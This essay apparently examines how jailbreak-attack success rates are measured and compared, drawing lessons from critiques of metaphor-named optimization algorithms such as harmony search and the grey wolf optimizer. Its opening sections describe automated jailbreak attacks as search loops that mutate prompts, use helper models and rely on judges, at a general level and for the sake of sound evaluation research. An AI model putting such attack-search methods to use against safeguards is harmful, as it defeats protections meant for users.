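# Comparing Jailbreak Attacks Fairly: Lessons from Metaphor-Named Optimization Algorithms

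## Search algorithms, jailbreak attacks and success rates

A jailbreak attack is a procedure meant to make a language model comply with a request that its developers trained it to refuse. In many attacks, a program automatically writes a prompt, checks the model's response and writes another prompt. Researchers who publish a new attack usually report its attack success rate (ASR), roughly the share of harmful requests that the model answered under the attack, and compare it with the rates for earlier attacks. People also cite these rates as evidence that one model is safer than another.

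Optimization researchers, who look for inputs that minimize or maximize some quantity, have long compared methods in this way. Many of them work on metaheuristics, general search procedures that propose candidate solutions, score them and use the scores to propose better ones. Over the past two decades the field has filled with metaphor-named algorithms, metaheuristics that their inventors describe in the vocabulary of an animal, physical or social process. Camacho-Villalón, Dorigo and Stützle (2022), in *Exposing the grey wolf, moth-flame, whale, firefly, bat, and antlion algorithms*, rewrote six highly cited ones in standard terms and found only components that older methods already had. They also criticized the evidence for such algorithms, which often comes from comparisons with outdated rivals on a few easy test problems.

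Automated jailbreak attacks are also search procedures, and new ones keep appearing under new names with new success rates. Whether this literature has the same faults as the literature on metaphor-named optimization algorithms depends partly on how similar the two kinds of search are and partly on what an attack success rate (ASR) measures.

### The search loop

In black-box optimization, an algorithm searches for a list of $d$ numbers, $x$, that makes the output of a function $f$ small, where $f(x)$ is a single number. The algorithm can evaluate $f$ at any $x$, but without access to its formula or gradient. *The CMA Evolution Strategy* (Hansen, 2016) outlines randomized search in this setting as a loop in which the algorithm draws a batch of points from a probability distribution, evaluates $f$ at each point, uses the values to adjust the distribution, and repeats until a stopping rule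 applies.

Hansen does not require the loop to find the best $x$, since doing so is often infeasible in practice and often unnecessary. He measures the effort of a search by the number of times it evaluates $f$, and he holds that any measure of performance must include both this number and the value reached. Reporting only that an algorithm got $f$ down to 0.01 is therefore incomplete, because it might have taken a hundred evaluations or a hundred million.

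Loosely, the algorithm proposes candidates, scores them, keeps some and repeats until the budget runs out. *A History of Metaheuristics* (Sörensen, Sevaux and Glover, 2017) uses "metaheuristic" both for a general framework for this kind of search, independent of any one problem, and for a specific algorithm built from that framework. The distinction matters when someone announces a new method, because two programs can share no code and still implement the same framework.

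Evolution strategies are among the oldest examples, and Beyer and Schwefel (2002), in *Evolution strategies*, trace them to Germany in the 1960s. In the simple early form that Sörensen and colleagues describe, the algorithm changes one solution at random, compares the new version with the old one, and keeps the better of the two as the parent for the next round. A standard test for such methods is the sphere function, which adds up the squares of the coordinates and so has its minimum, zero, at the origin. Suppose the parent is (3, 1), with value 10. A random change produces (2.4, 1.3), with value 7.45, and that point becomes the new parent. The next change produces (2.9, 1.5), with value 10.66, and the algorithm discards it.

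Later evolution strategies work with a population. Camacho-Villalón and colleagues break them into four operations: choosing parents, recombining them (for instance by averaging their coordinates), mutating the result with a small random vector, and choosing survivors. There are two standard ways to choose survivors from $\mu$ parents and $\lambda$ offspring. A $(\mu + \lambda)$ strategy keeps the best $\mu$ of parents and offspring together. A $(\mu, \lambda)$ strategy keeps the best $\mu$ of the offspring alone, so it may lose the best point found so far.

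Particle swarm optimization (PSO), which dates from 1995, moves its candidates around instead of breeding them. Each candidate, or particle, has a position and a velocity, and in the standard version that Camacho-Villalón and colleagues give, both change at every step:

$$x^i_{t+1} = x^i_t + v^i_{t+1}$$

$$v^i_{t+1} = \omega v^i_t + \varphi_1 a^i_t \odot (p^i_t - x^i_t) + \varphi_2 b^i_t \odot (l^i_t - x^i_t)$$

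Here $i$ indexes the particle and $t$ the step. The vector $x^i_t$ is the particle's current position, which is also the candidate solution, and $v^i_t$ is its velocity. The best position this particle has visited is $p^i_t$, and $l^i_t$ is the best position of the best particle in its neighborhood. The inertia weight $\omega$ sets how much of the old velocity carries over, and the acceleration coefficients $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$ set the strength of the pull toward $p^i_t$ and $l^i_t$, respectively. The random vectors $a^i_t$ and $b^i_t$, usually with entries between 0 and 1, make the movement vary, and $\odot$ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication.

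A one-dimensional example shows how a particle moves when the function to minimize is $f(x) = x^2$. Suppose the particle has just moved from 3 to 4, so its velocity is 1 and its personal best position is still 3. The neighborhood's best position is 1. With $\omega = 0.7$, both coefficients at 1.5, and random draws of 0.4 and 0.5, the new velocity is $0.7 - 0.6 - 2.25 = -2.15$, so the particle reverses direction and moves to 1.85. Under the rule in the survey *Particle Swarm Optimization* (2018), a new position replaces the personal best only if it gives a lower value of $f$. The value at 1.85 is about 3.4, compared with 9 at 3, so 1.85 becomes the personal best, while the neighborhood's best stays at 1. A good position influences every particle at once if the neighborhood is the whole swarm, but its influence spreads slowly if each neighborhood includes only adjacent particles in a ring.

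PSO's vocabulary comes from bird flocking and social behavior, and that of evolution strategies comes from biology, so a metaphor doesn't prove that a method lacks substance. One can write PSO's update without mentioning birds, as above, and then compare it term by term with another method's update. Camacho-Villalón and colleagues analyzed the grey wolf optimizer and its relatives this way.

### Jailbreak attacks as search

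Adaptive attacks on language models adjust to the defense they face. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes most of them as an optimization loop of four repeated steps. The candidates in this loop may be whole prompts or text placed around a harmful request. The attack makes new candidates by altering words, combining earlier candidates or having a helper model rewrite them.

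Some of this closely resembles an evolution strategy, and researchers describe it that way. The toolkit *EasyJailbreak* (2024) has components called "selector" and "mutator", and the taxonomy *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) has a category for population-based evolutionary search. PSO carries over less easily because it moves particles part of the way from one point to another, and there is no obvious text a third of the way between two sentences. Nasr and colleagues also note that small changes in wording can have large, unpredictable effects on a model's behavior, so a near neighbor of a good candidate may be useless.

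The source of the score depends on the attacker's access to the target. The target is the model under attack and its settings, such as its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and its sampling temperature, which controls how much its responses vary. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access, in which the attacker sees the model's internals, only the probabilities it assigns to possible outputs, or only the finished text. With probabilities, an attacker can tell that one candidate came closer to success than another when the target refused both. With only text, two refusals may look the same, and the attack then has to rely on a judge, which is the person, rule or model that decides whether a response counts as a success. The judge that guides the search can differ from the one that decides the published result.

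An attack's budget has more parts than the budget in Hansen's setting, which is mostly a count of evaluations. An attack uses target responses and may also use helper-model calls, computation, money and time. In *Fair ASR*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) use the target call as their main unit. Each response the target generates counts as one call, even when several arrive in a batch, and they count calls to the attacker's helper model separately. They prefer this to a single total of computation because outsiders generally cannot find out how much computation a closed commercial model uses, and because attacks that use equal computation can have very different amounts of access to the target.

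### What a success rate counts

A goal is one harmful request from the test set. The attack may try many prompts to get it answered. Suppose there are $n$ goals $g_1, \dots, g_n$ and the attack may obtain up to $B$ responses for each. Write $r_{i,b}$ for the $b$-th response on goal $i$, and let the judge $J$ return 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. In the formulation of He and colleagues, with the letters changed,

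$$s_i(B) = \max_{1 \le b \le B} J(g_i, r_{i,b}), \qquad \mathrm{ASR}(B) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i(B).$$

Because of the maximum, a goal counts as a success if a single response succeeds. Suppose an attack has 200 goals, is limited to 20 responses per goal, and stops working on a goal at its first success. If it succeeds on 130 goals, the ASR is 65%. But the 70 failed goals used up 1,400 responses, so at most about 8.5% of all responses succeeded. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, a position paper from the NeurIPS 2025 machine-learning conference, that the name "attack success rate" is misleading here because the rate is a share of goals, not of attacks.

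The formula can also measure different quantities. Under a one-shot rule, the attack gets one response per goal. Under a best-of-K rule, it succeeds if any of K responses passes, which can only raise the rate. For attacks that use fixed prompt templates, the ASR also depends on whether it covers all the templates together or only the best one. Suppose there are ten goals and three templates, where the first template works on goals 1 to 4, the second on goals 4 to 6 and the third on goals 6 to 8. The ASR is 80% if a goal counts as met when any template works on it, but 40% if only the single best template counts. Even the 40% may overstate how well that template works, since it was chosen for its results on these same ten goals and might do worse on new ones.

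Chouldechova and colleagues found that authors had used the label "Top-1" for both of these template rates. Their literature review also found that definitions of ASR were often ambiguous and that the code released with a paper often left out the calculation. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the wider practice of probing AI systems for failures and found no consensus on its scope, structure or criteria for success.

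### When two rates are comparable

Suppose a team tests its new attack and an older one on the same model and gets ASRs of 0.65 and 0.40. The new attack scored higher in that experiment. To examine what else follows, Chouldechova and colleagues use a hypothetical clinical trial with the same numbers, in which 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% on the standard one. Concluding that patients in general would survive longer on the new treatment requires an inference from the people in the trial to a larger population. Calling the treatment superior is a further step, an evaluation that also depends on whether three-year survival is the right measure, given side effects and costs.

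The researchers therefore want to compare two underlying quantities, or estimands, which the observed rates only estimate. For an attack, the estimand is the probability that it succeeds on a goal from the population of interest, by the true criterion of success, under stated conditions and a stated counting rule. Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that, if both hold, make a comparison of ASRs meaningful.

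Chouldechova and colleagues call the first requirement conceptual coherence, which means that the two estimands must be comparable. If a clinical trial reported two-year survival for a new treatment and three-year survival for the old one, the results would not show that the new treatment was better. Everyone alive after three years was also alive after two, so a new treatment that did nothing could come out ahead. Enrolling more patients would make the estimates more precise but would not remove the gap between the estimands. An ASR that allows many responses per goal has the same advantage over one that allows a single response, and Chouldechova and colleagues found such comparisons in well-known jailbreak papers.

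Taken strictly, the condition excludes some valid comparisons, because a mismatch in the counting rule undermines a claimed win only when it favors the winner. If an attack allowed one response per goal beats a rival allowed fifty, then, sampling error aside and with everything else equal, it would also have beaten the rival at one response each, since the rival's success rate with one response cannot exceed its rate with fifty. Unfortunately, in the published cases the new method tends to have the more generous rule.

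The second condition is measurement validity, which means that each ASR has to be a sound measurement of its own estimand. An ASR can fail this condition because the goals in the test set do not represent the population of interest, or because the judge's verdicts depart from the true criterion. Using the same procedure for both attacks does not guarantee validity, since the judge may make more mistakes on one attack's outputs than on the other's. Nor is it strictly necessary. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of measuring toxic speech in Canada, where the same definition has to apply in English and French but the tests have to differ. A precise criterion can also be a bad one. If unsafe behavior were defined as any response containing the word "hibiscus", one could measure it perfectly and learn nothing about safety.

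None of this applies to red-teaming done only to show that a failure is possible, because one real example is enough for that.

The validity condition is also where the two fields differ most. Anyone can recompute the sphere function's value at (3, 1). *COCO* (Hansen, Auger and colleagues, 2016) presents a platform for comparing optimizers on which the algorithm receives only function values, while the researchers know the functions. A run solves a problem when it reaches a preset value, such as $f(x)$ below 0.01, so deciding whether it succeeded requires no judgment. The platform then compares optimizers by the number of evaluations they needed to reach that value.

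Some test problems are noisy, including a suite of 30 in COCO, so "exact" needs some qualification. But researchers built these problems and understand the noise in them, and repetition usually reduces its effect. A target that samples its responses at random adds roughly this kind of noise to a jailbreak experiment. If a judge accepts a certain kind of useless answer as a success, however, it will probably keep doing so, and a thousand more trials will only give a more precise estimate of the wrong number. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six ways of judging responses and found that their agreement with human labels differed substantially, even when they used the same underlying model. Each failed response that a judge wrongly passes can add a success to the ASR, and there is no formula for checking the result.

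## How renamed algorithms were taken apart

Some of the best-known optimization methods began as metaphors, and even harsh critics of metaphor-named algorithms think a few of these were worth having. Simulated annealing, from 1983, takes its metaphor from the slow cooling of metal or glass, which lets the atoms settle into an arrangement with few defects. The algorithm changes a solution at random and keeps any improvement. It also keeps some changes for the worse, typically with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$, where $\Delta$ is the increase in $f$ and $T$ is a "temperature" that falls during the run. If a change raises $f$ by 1, the algorithm keeps it about 61% of the time at $T = 2$ but less than 1% of the time at $T = 0.2$. Early in a run, when $T$ is high, the algorithm can therefore move away from a solution that no small change would improve but that is far from the best available.

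Sörensen (2013), in *Metaheuristics*, considers this acceptance of worse solutions the real novelty of simulated annealing. He also credits evolutionary algorithms with new operators such as crossover, which combines existing solutions into new ones. Ant colony optimization, which Marco Dorigo introduced in 1992, added a shared memory. Its "ants" are processes that build solutions piece by piece, for instance a delivery route out of road segments. After each round, the program raises the recorded value of the pieces that appeared in good solutions, and later ants pick those pieces more often. Real ants similarly leave scent on a trail to food. Dorigo later took apart the grey wolf optimizer with two coauthors, so their critique is unlikely to be an objection to metaphors as such.

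Papers on these early methods also used new terms, calling solutions "individuals" and changes "mutations", which made the papers harder for other optimization researchers to read. But readers who learned the terms learned some new ideas with them.

In 1997 Fred Glover, who had coined the word "metaheuristic", remarked sarcastically in a book that it was perhaps surprising that nobody had yet based a method on bees. Sörensen recounts that bee algorithms appeared in 2004, 2005 and 2006, and that other algorithms were based on flies, termites, fireflies and glowworms.

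*Sharks, Zombies and Volleyball*, by Campelo and Aranha, draws on the Evolutionary Computation Bestiary, a humorous online catalog of metaphor-named algorithms that the two have kept since 2014. They started it after coming across a paper on "cat swarm optimization". The catalog shows a few new methods a year between 2000 and 2008, more than one a month from 2009 to 2013, and about two a month after that. By July 2021 it had around 260 entries, including four based on whales and three on football. The six most prolific authors had each created between six and ten algorithms.

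Other counts differ. *Nature-Inspired Algorithms in Optimization* (2024) counts more than 200 algorithms and variants, from an incomplete survey. *Two Criteria for Performance Analysis of Optimization Algorithms* (2024) cites a 2023 paper by Ma and colleagues whose title refers to a list of more than 500. The counts used different inclusion rules, so the increase from 260 to 500 is weak evidence of growth. Even the lowest total is large for methods that mostly share a simple structure. Campelo and Aranha give the example of a bird dropping a cuckoo's egg from its nest and a scout bee going exploring, which both stand for generating a new random solution because the search has stalled.

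### Harmony search

In 2010, Dennis Weyland made one of the first detailed cases against such an algorithm, harmony search. Geem and two coauthors had introduced it in 2001 with the metaphor of musicians playing together. In Sörensen's translation of its terms, a "harmony" is a solution, a "note" is the value of one variable, the "harmony memory" is the current set of solutions, and a harmony that "sounds better" has a better value of the function.

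In ordinary terms, the algorithm builds one new solution per round. For each variable, it either draws a fresh random value or copies the value from some solution in the memory, perhaps with a small change. If the new solution beats the worst one in the memory, it replaces that one. Suppose the memory holds (1, 5), (2, 7) and (4, 6), and the task is to minimize the sphere function, on which these points score 26, 53 and 52. The algorithm copies the 1 from the first solution and the 6 from the third, then changes the 6 to 5.8. The new point scores 34.64, so it replaces (2, 7).

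A $(\mu + \lambda)$ evolution strategy with a single offspring per round, written $(\mu + 1)$, does the same thing as harmony search. Ingo Rechenberg proposed this strategy in 1973, almost 30 years before harmony search. In *A critical analysis of the harmony search algorithm*, Weyland (2015) formally proves that harmony search is a special case of evolution strategies. The best possible version of harmony search therefore can't outperform the best possible evolution strategy, because every version of harmony search is itself an evolution strategy. The proof doesn't show that any particular evolution strategy beats any particular version of harmony search.

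Geem published a rebuttal, and Sörensen quotes a sentence from it in which Geem reports that he searched Wikipedia and could not find the $(\mu + 1)$ strategy there. Geem also made stronger arguments. He pointed out that he had designed harmony search for discrete problems, such as choosing a route, while evolution strategies came from problems with continuous variables. He also objected that the $(\mu + 1)$ strategy, in the description he found, picks two parents and recombines them, which harmony search never does.

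The first point is about the designers' intentions, which don't affect whether two procedures have the same steps. The second is more serious, but evolution strategies have several standard forms of recombination. In the "global" forms, each coordinate of the offspring can come from a different member of the population, as in harmony search. Geem finally argued that an algorithm survives by being fitter than its rivals rather than by being novel. Weyland's proof limits that argument for harmony search, but the argument is a fair reply to many later critiques.

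The criticism had little effect on the popularity of harmony search. Weyland searched Google Scholar for the name in 2010 and got somewhat over 500 results, and Sörensen got almost 3,000 two years later. Castelli, Manzoni and colleagues found in *Salp Swarm Optimization* (2021) that researchers still used harmony search widely and still described its performance as superior in several papers.

In a paper published online in 2013 and in the journal's 2015 volume, Sörensen extended the criticism from single algorithms to the whole practice. He asks the reader to imagine a physics article that renames quarks "meat" and electrons "vegetables" and announces a new theory of matter. He thinks that physicists would laugh at it, and that optimization journals had been printing the equivalent for years. In his view, metaphors had gone from inspiring algorithms to justifying them, so an author could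 defend a design choice by saying that bats behave that way.

Sörensen blames reviewers as well as authors. He says the field plays what Burke and colleagues called the "up-the-wall game", in which the only aim is to get higher than the others. Journals accepted papers that beat the best known results and rejected papers that explained why a method worked. Authors responded by tuning their parameters to individual test problems, and some even tuned the random seed, the number that determines a program's sequence of random draws. Sörensen compares asking which of two whole frameworks is better to asking whether Chinese cooking is better than French. He wanted authors to explain a new method in standard terms, split it into components, say which earlier methods used each one, and find out which components contribute to its performance.

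### The grey wolf optimizer without the wolves

Camacho-Villalón and colleagues follow this program closely in their 2022 analysis of six algorithms. They chose the six from the Bestiary because these algorithms were highly cited and address problems with continuous variables. One of them, the grey wolf optimizer, which Mirjalili and two coauthors published in 2014, had 8,468 citations by June 2022. For each algorithm, Camacho-Villalón and colleagues ask whether the metaphor brings in useful ideas for solving optimization problems (usefulness) and whether those ideas were new to the field at the time (novelty).

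The first step is to replace the metaphor with plain terms. In the grey wolf paper, the alpha, beta and delta wolves that lead the pack are the three best solutions in the current round, and the omega wolves that follow them are all the others. "Encircling" the prey means averaging three points, and "attacking" it means shrinking a parameter.

What remains is an update rule. Let $h^1_t$, $h^2_t$ and $h^3_t$ be the three best solutions at step $t$, and let $x^i_t$ be the position of solution $i$, as in PSO. With the letters changed from their paper, the rule first computes three points,

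$$s^k_t = h^k_t - \alpha_t\,(2r^k_t - 1) \odot \left|\,2q^k_t \odot h^k_t - x^i_t\,\right|, \qquad k = 1, 2, 3,$$

and then moves the solution to their average:

$$x^i_{t+1} = \frac{s^1_t + s^2_t + s^3_t}{3}.$$

The vectors $r^k_t$ and $q^k_t$ contain random numbers between 0 and 1, the bars mean the absolute value of each coordinate, and $\alpha_t$ falls steadily from 2 to 0 over the run. Each point $s^k_t$ is thus one of the three best solutions, displaced by a random multiple of roughly its distance from the current solution. ("Roughly" because the factor $2q^k_t$ multiplies the best position itself instead of the difference, which gives the rule a bias toward the zero point.)

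Suppose the search has one dimension, the three best solutions are at 2, 3 and 4, and the particle is at 10. The inner factor $2q$ is 1 each time, and the outer factor $\alpha(2r - 1)$ is 0.5. The particle's distances from the three solutions are 8, 7 and 6, so the three points are $2 - 4 = -2$, $3 - 3.5 = -0.5$ and $4 - 3 = 1$. The particle moves to their average, $-0.5$, which is past all three best solutions. If the outer factor had been $-0.5$ each time, the particle would have moved to 6.5.

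Next, Camacho-Villalón and colleagues set the rule beside Standard PSO 2011, a revision of the PSO update. It also computes three points, one of which is the particle's own position $x^i_t$. The other two lie in the direction of the particle's personal best and its neighborhood's best:

$$P^i_t = x^i_t + \varphi_1 a^i_t \odot (p^i_t - x^i_t), \qquad L^i_t = x^i_t + \varphi_2 b^i_t \odot (l^i_t - x^i_t).$$

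The center of the three points is $c^i_t = (x^i_t + P^i_t + L^i_t)/3$. The algorithm draws a random point from the ball centered at $c^i_t$ with $x^i_t$ on its surface, then adds a share of the old velocity to get the new position. Suppose the particle is again at 10, its personal best is at 4, its neighborhood's best is at 2, and both random pulls, $\varphi_1 a$ and $\varphi_2 b$, equal 1. The three points are then 10, 4 and 2, and their center is about 5.3, so the random point falls between about 0.7 and 10.

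Both rules use the center of a triangle formed from positions already available to the algorithm. Every grey wolf particle builds its triangle from the same three leaders, while each PSO particle uses its own position, the best position it has found and the best position found in its neighborhood. Standard PSO 2011 then samples from a region around the center, whereas the grey wolf optimizer moves the particle directly to the center, with no velocity.

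For this last feature, the authors turn to another relative, a family called simple dynamic particle swarms that Peña described in 2008. Its general rule is

$$x^i_{t+1} = x^i_t + \varepsilon\,(y - x^i_t),$$

where $y$ combines the positions of two or more particles, for instance as a weighted average. With $\varepsilon = 1$ the particle jumps straight to $y$. If $y$ is the equally weighted average of three points, this is the second grey wolf equation. The match is good but not perfect, because the three points in the grey wolf rule are randomly displaced copies of the leaders and no particle has to have been there.

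The outer factor in the formula is as likely to be positive as negative, so removing the absolute value would not change the probability of any move. For the same reason, the displacements cancel on average, and the expected new position is the average of the three leaders (3 in the example), wherever the particle was before. Its old position only affects how widely the new one may scatter. The rule therefore draws a new position around the leaders, whereas in Standard PSO 2011 the particle's own position helps to fix the center. This difference does not make the method new, because Lones (2020), in *Mitigating Metaphors*, groups the grey wolf optimizer with methods that sample from a region around good solutions, and notes that a PSO variant called Bare Bones PSO did this earlier.

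The wolf metaphor also fails the usefulness test, according to Camacho-Villalón and colleagues. The algorithm's creators reported that it tended to get stuck in local solutions. As far as the critics can tell, this refers to a first version without the outer random factor, and the creators added that factor to fix the problem. The algorithm represents only two of the seven hunting steps in the original paper. The search for new prey, which the factor is supposed to depict, isn't one of the seven.

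### Moths, whales, fireflies, bats, antlions and cuckoos

Camacho-Villalón and colleagues reach the same verdict on the other five algorithms, tracing the moth-flame, whale, firefly and bat algorithms to PSO and the antlion optimizer to evolution strategies. Some of these matches are closer than others, and the formulas in the analysis show where they are loose.

In the moth-flame algorithm, the particle with rank $k$ moves around $g^k$, the $k$-th best of all personal bests:

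$$x^i_{t+1} = g^k_t + \phi_t\,\left|g^k_t - x^i_t\right|.$$

The coefficient $\phi_t$ comes from a formula for a spiral, $e^{\delta}\cos(2\pi\delta)$ with a random $\delta$. The number of targets shrinks during the run until every particle follows the single best one. Extrapolation PSO, from 2007, has an update with the same general form when one of its coefficients is set to zero. According to the critics, the only remaining difference is how particles choose what to follow, but the coefficient also differs. In extrapolation PSO it is always positive and depends on how much worse the particle is than the best one, while the moth-flame coefficient is random and can change sign.

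Real moths that spiral around a lamp never get away, so their behavior is a poor model for a search. The algorithm's inventor noticed this problem and assigned his moths to changing lamps. Because of that change, critics doubt that the moths contributed anything.

The whale optimization algorithm chooses among three moves at each step. Two of them are the grey wolf rule with a single target, which is the best solution in one move and a randomly chosen solution in the other. The third is the moth-flame spiral around the best solution. Mirjalili was an author of all three papers. The whale paper acknowledges a resemblance to the grey wolf optimizer but does not mention that its equation for the whales' bubble spirals is the same as the moth-flame equation.

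In the firefly algorithm, each solution moves toward every better solution in turn and adds some noise. It covers a fraction $\iota e^{-\gamma d^2}$ of the distance $d$ between them, where $\iota$ and $\gamma$ are constants. With both constants at 1, a solution moves 78% of the way to a better one at distance 0.5 and less than 2% of the way to one at distance 2. Camacho-Villalón and colleagues reconstruct this algorithm from three PSO variants published between 2004 and 2008. One supplies the basic move, another supplies the exponential coefficient, and the third lets many neighbors influence a particle at once. The coefficient depends on distance in the firefly algorithm and on solution quality in the PSO variant that supplies it, which they call a minor difference.

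The bat algorithm computes its velocities as standard PSO does with the inertia weight set to 1 and the pull toward the personal best removed. It also occasionally tries a random point near the best solution and accepts it with a probability that falls during the run. The critics trace this second part to simulated annealing, which uses the same kind of falling schedule. But simulated annealing uses its random test to accept some worse solutions. The bat rule, as the critics write it out, applies the test only to points that already beat the best solution, so the test can only reject improvements.

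The antlion optimizer recombines solutions with the best one found so far, mutates them, and keeps the best $\mu$ of parents and offspring, which makes it a $(\mu + \lambda)$ evolution strategy apart from the order of two steps. For each coordinate of each mutation, it simulates an ant's random walk as a long series of steps of $+1$ or $-1$. The endpoint approximately follows a normal distribution, so Camacho-Villalón and colleagues replace the walk with a single normal draw. After 100 steps, for example, the endpoint has mean 0 and standard deviation 10. The replacement is much simpler and does the same job, but its distribution differs because the original algorithm also rescales the endpoint to fit between fixed limits, whereas a normal draw has no limits.

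The two articles that introduced cuckoo search had almost 8,700 citations between them. In *An analysis of why cuckoo search does not bring any novel ideas*, Camacho-Villalón, Dorigo and Stützle (2022) match the algorithm to the $(\mu + \lambda)$ evolution strategy of 1981 plus a recombination step from differential evolution, a 1997 method that changes one solution by adding the difference between two others. Cuckoo search draws its mutations from a Lévy distribution, which occasionally produces very large steps, but other researchers had used that distribution in evolutionary algorithms by 2002. Because cuckoo search recombines at the end of a round instead of the beginning, it has to evaluate its solutions twice per round.

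The authors add a third test, sound motivation. The natural behavior must be an optimization process, or at least contain parts usable in an algorithm, and the algorithm must represent that behavior properly. The cuckoo algorithm keeps the best eggs for the next generation, but nothing in the description of real cuckoos involves selecting eggs for quality. The salp swarm algorithm similarly misrepresents physics. Castelli and colleagues found that its inventors, who appealed to Newton's laws, had computed acceleration by dividing the final velocity by the initial velocity.

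Camacho-Villalón and colleagues also found that the cuckoo search paper and its authors' released code describe different algorithms. In the paper, each round changes one randomly chosen solution and compares it with another random one. In the code, each round changes every solution and compares it with its own previous version. The paper also replaces a share of the worst solutions, while the code recombines randomly selected ones. Anyone who claims that cuckoo search is or isn't an older method therefore has to specify which version they mean. The critics' claim that it matches an older method applies to the version in the code.

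### How close is close enough?

According to section headings in the 2022 analysis, the grey wolf optimizer "is PSO", and so are the moth, whale, firefly and bat algorithms. The evidence mostly supports a weaker claim, that the parts of these algorithms are old or closely resemble old ones. This is still a serious charge against papers that announced new methods, but it doesn't establish that the algorithms are identical to PSO, and the evidence is much weaker than Weyland's proof for harmony search.

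Camacho-Villalón and colleagues acknowledge that they know of no PSO variant with exactly the moth-flame algorithm's rule for choosing neighbors. They argue that the idea is nonetheless old, because evolutionary algorithms had long selected solutions by rank, and a 2011 PSO variant weighted neighbors by rank and gradually reduced their number. Both precedents are real, but if a critic may take one part from each of several published methods and also count near matches, almost any update rule has precedents, probably including that of standard PSO.

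A difference that critics call minor may still be important. In standard PSO, the pull on a particle grows with its distance from the target, while in the firefly algorithm it weakens with distance. Lones points out that this makes the interactions local, which could help on functions with many separate valleys because one group of solutions can explore a valley without the others pulling it away. He adds that it is unclear whether this works better than the methods PSO researchers already had for such functions, such as running several swarms. An experiment that changed only this component could test whether the difference matters.

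After describing 32 of these algorithms in plain language, Lones answers the question of whether they are novel with "Yes and no". Nearly all of them are new in that they would take a different path through a given search space than any existing algorithm would, but swapping one operator in a known method is enough to achieve that. He finds it hard to argue that any of the 32 is a new framework, though he does find some ideas with no real counterpart in the PSO literature, such as the biologically informed random walks in cuckoo search. He also warns that PSO researchers sometimes explored the shared ideas later than the metaphor-named papers did. For the six algorithms in the 2022 analysis, the dates do support the critics, although Standard PSO 2011 came only three years before the grey wolf algorithm.

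Fister, Hozjan and colleagues (2026), in *Framework for identifying the equivalence between Nature-Inspired Metaheuristics*, object that claims of the form "algorithm A is B" are based mainly on theory, without regard to how the algorithms behave. They propose a behavioral test in which two algorithms start from the same population and a tuning program adjusts the parameters of one until it imitates the other as closely as possible. They describe each run by a list of numbers that measure the quality of the solutions and the paths they took. They call the algorithms equivalent if the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, is above 0.99.

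In theory, the researchers suggest, simplified versions of PSO and the firefly algorithm should be equivalent, because their formulas are the same after a rearrangement:

$$x + \beta\,(x^* - x) + \alpha\left(\epsilon - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) = (1 - \beta)\,x + \beta x^* + \alpha\left(\epsilon - \tfrac{1}{2}\right),$$

where $x^*$ is the best solution so far and $\epsilon$ is random. For the better-known original algorithms, such as bat and PSO, the researchers found high similarity hard or impossible to reach with the computing power they had.

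This result counts against the claim that one algorithm "is" the other, but hardly against the component analysis. PSO with a ring of neighbors and PSO with one big neighborhood would also take different paths, and everyone calls both PSO. A failed search for matching parameters also doesn't prove that none exist, and the experiments used only the sphere function. The behavioral test measures whether two programs do nearly the same thing, but the critics had asked whether the inventors contributed an idea, and an algorithm can easily behave differently without contributing one.

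Neither question is about performance. If one method is a special case of another, as harmony search is, it can't outperform the best version of the general method. If two methods only share components, either could be better, because the combination and the default settings can make a large difference. An unoriginal algorithm may be excellent, as Geem's remark about fitness implies, and only tests can show whether it is, such as a later benchmark of 294 implementations. Seven unoriginal algorithms also don't prove that hundreds of others are unoriginal, particularly since the critics picked famous ones. Camacho-Villalón and colleagues admit that proving this for all or most of them would be very hard, and they want the burden of proof to fall on inventors, who should describe a new method in standard terms and show which idea is new and useful. This seems reasonable, since inventors know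 their own algorithm best and are the ones making the claim.

### What the proponents say

Researchers who favor nature-inspired design have a practical case for it that doesn't depend on novelty. Fausto, Reyna-Orta and colleagues (2019), in *From ants to whales*, point out that many classical methods need a usable gradient and easily get trapped in poor solutions, whereas metaheuristics work on almost any problem without much redesign. They see nature as a model of adaptive problem solving because it has repeatedly found good strategies for very different situations. Fister, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *A Brief Review of Nature-Inspired Algorithms for Optimization*, add that swarm methods share information among many solutions and are easy to run in parallel. They count cuckoo search and the firefly algorithm among the efficient algorithms, along with PSO and differential evolution. Yang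 helped invent the first two, so he is partly judging his own work.

Most of these advantages belong to population-based search in general, so PSO and evolution strategies have them too. Fausto and colleagues themselves observe that the general framework stays almost identical whatever phenomenon inspired the algorithm. The appeal to nature's success makes sense for evolution, which favors better-adapted organisms, and for ants, which find short paths to food, because a programmer can copy those mechanisms. But for most of the later metaphors, Camacho-Villalón and colleagues could not find out what quantity the animals were supposed to be optimizing.

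The two sides agree on more than the tone of the debate suggests. Fister and colleagues warned in that same 2013 review that true novelty is rare, and that the existence of about 28,000 species of fish is no reason to develop 28,000 fish algorithms. They also complained of researchers who invent algorithms just to publish. Campelo and Aranha, on the other side, don't object to inspiration. The chemist August Kekulé said that a daydream about a snake biting its own tail gave him the ring structure of benzene, and they note that chemists don't discuss benzene in terms of snake anatomy.

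Many inventors also appeal to the no-free-lunch theorems, which Wolpert and Macready published in 1997. The theorems state that all search algorithms perform equally well on average over every possible function on a finite search space. For example, if the space has two points, A and B, and $f$ is 0 or 1 at each, there are four possible functions. An algorithm that tries A first finds a 0 immediately on two of the four, and so does one that tries B first. Seeing the value at A doesn't help predict the value at B, because every combination of values occurs once across the four functions.

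The grey wolf paper cites the theorem as a reason to develop a new metaheuristic, and the antlion paper says the theorem "allows researchers to propose new algorithms". A 2021 paper gives a similar reason for an algorithm based on Ali Baba and the forty thieves. The reasoning is that no algorithm can be best at everything, so there will always be room for another.

Camacho-Villalón and colleagues reply that the theorems rest on unrealistic assumptions. Nobody needs to minimize every possible function, since most are patternless noise. The theorems also fail for continuous search spaces, which the grey wolf and antlion algorithms are meant to search. Even where the theorems hold, the argument is weak because they apply to the new algorithm too. Averaged over all functions, it can't beat random search, and any gains on the author's test problems are offset by losses on others.

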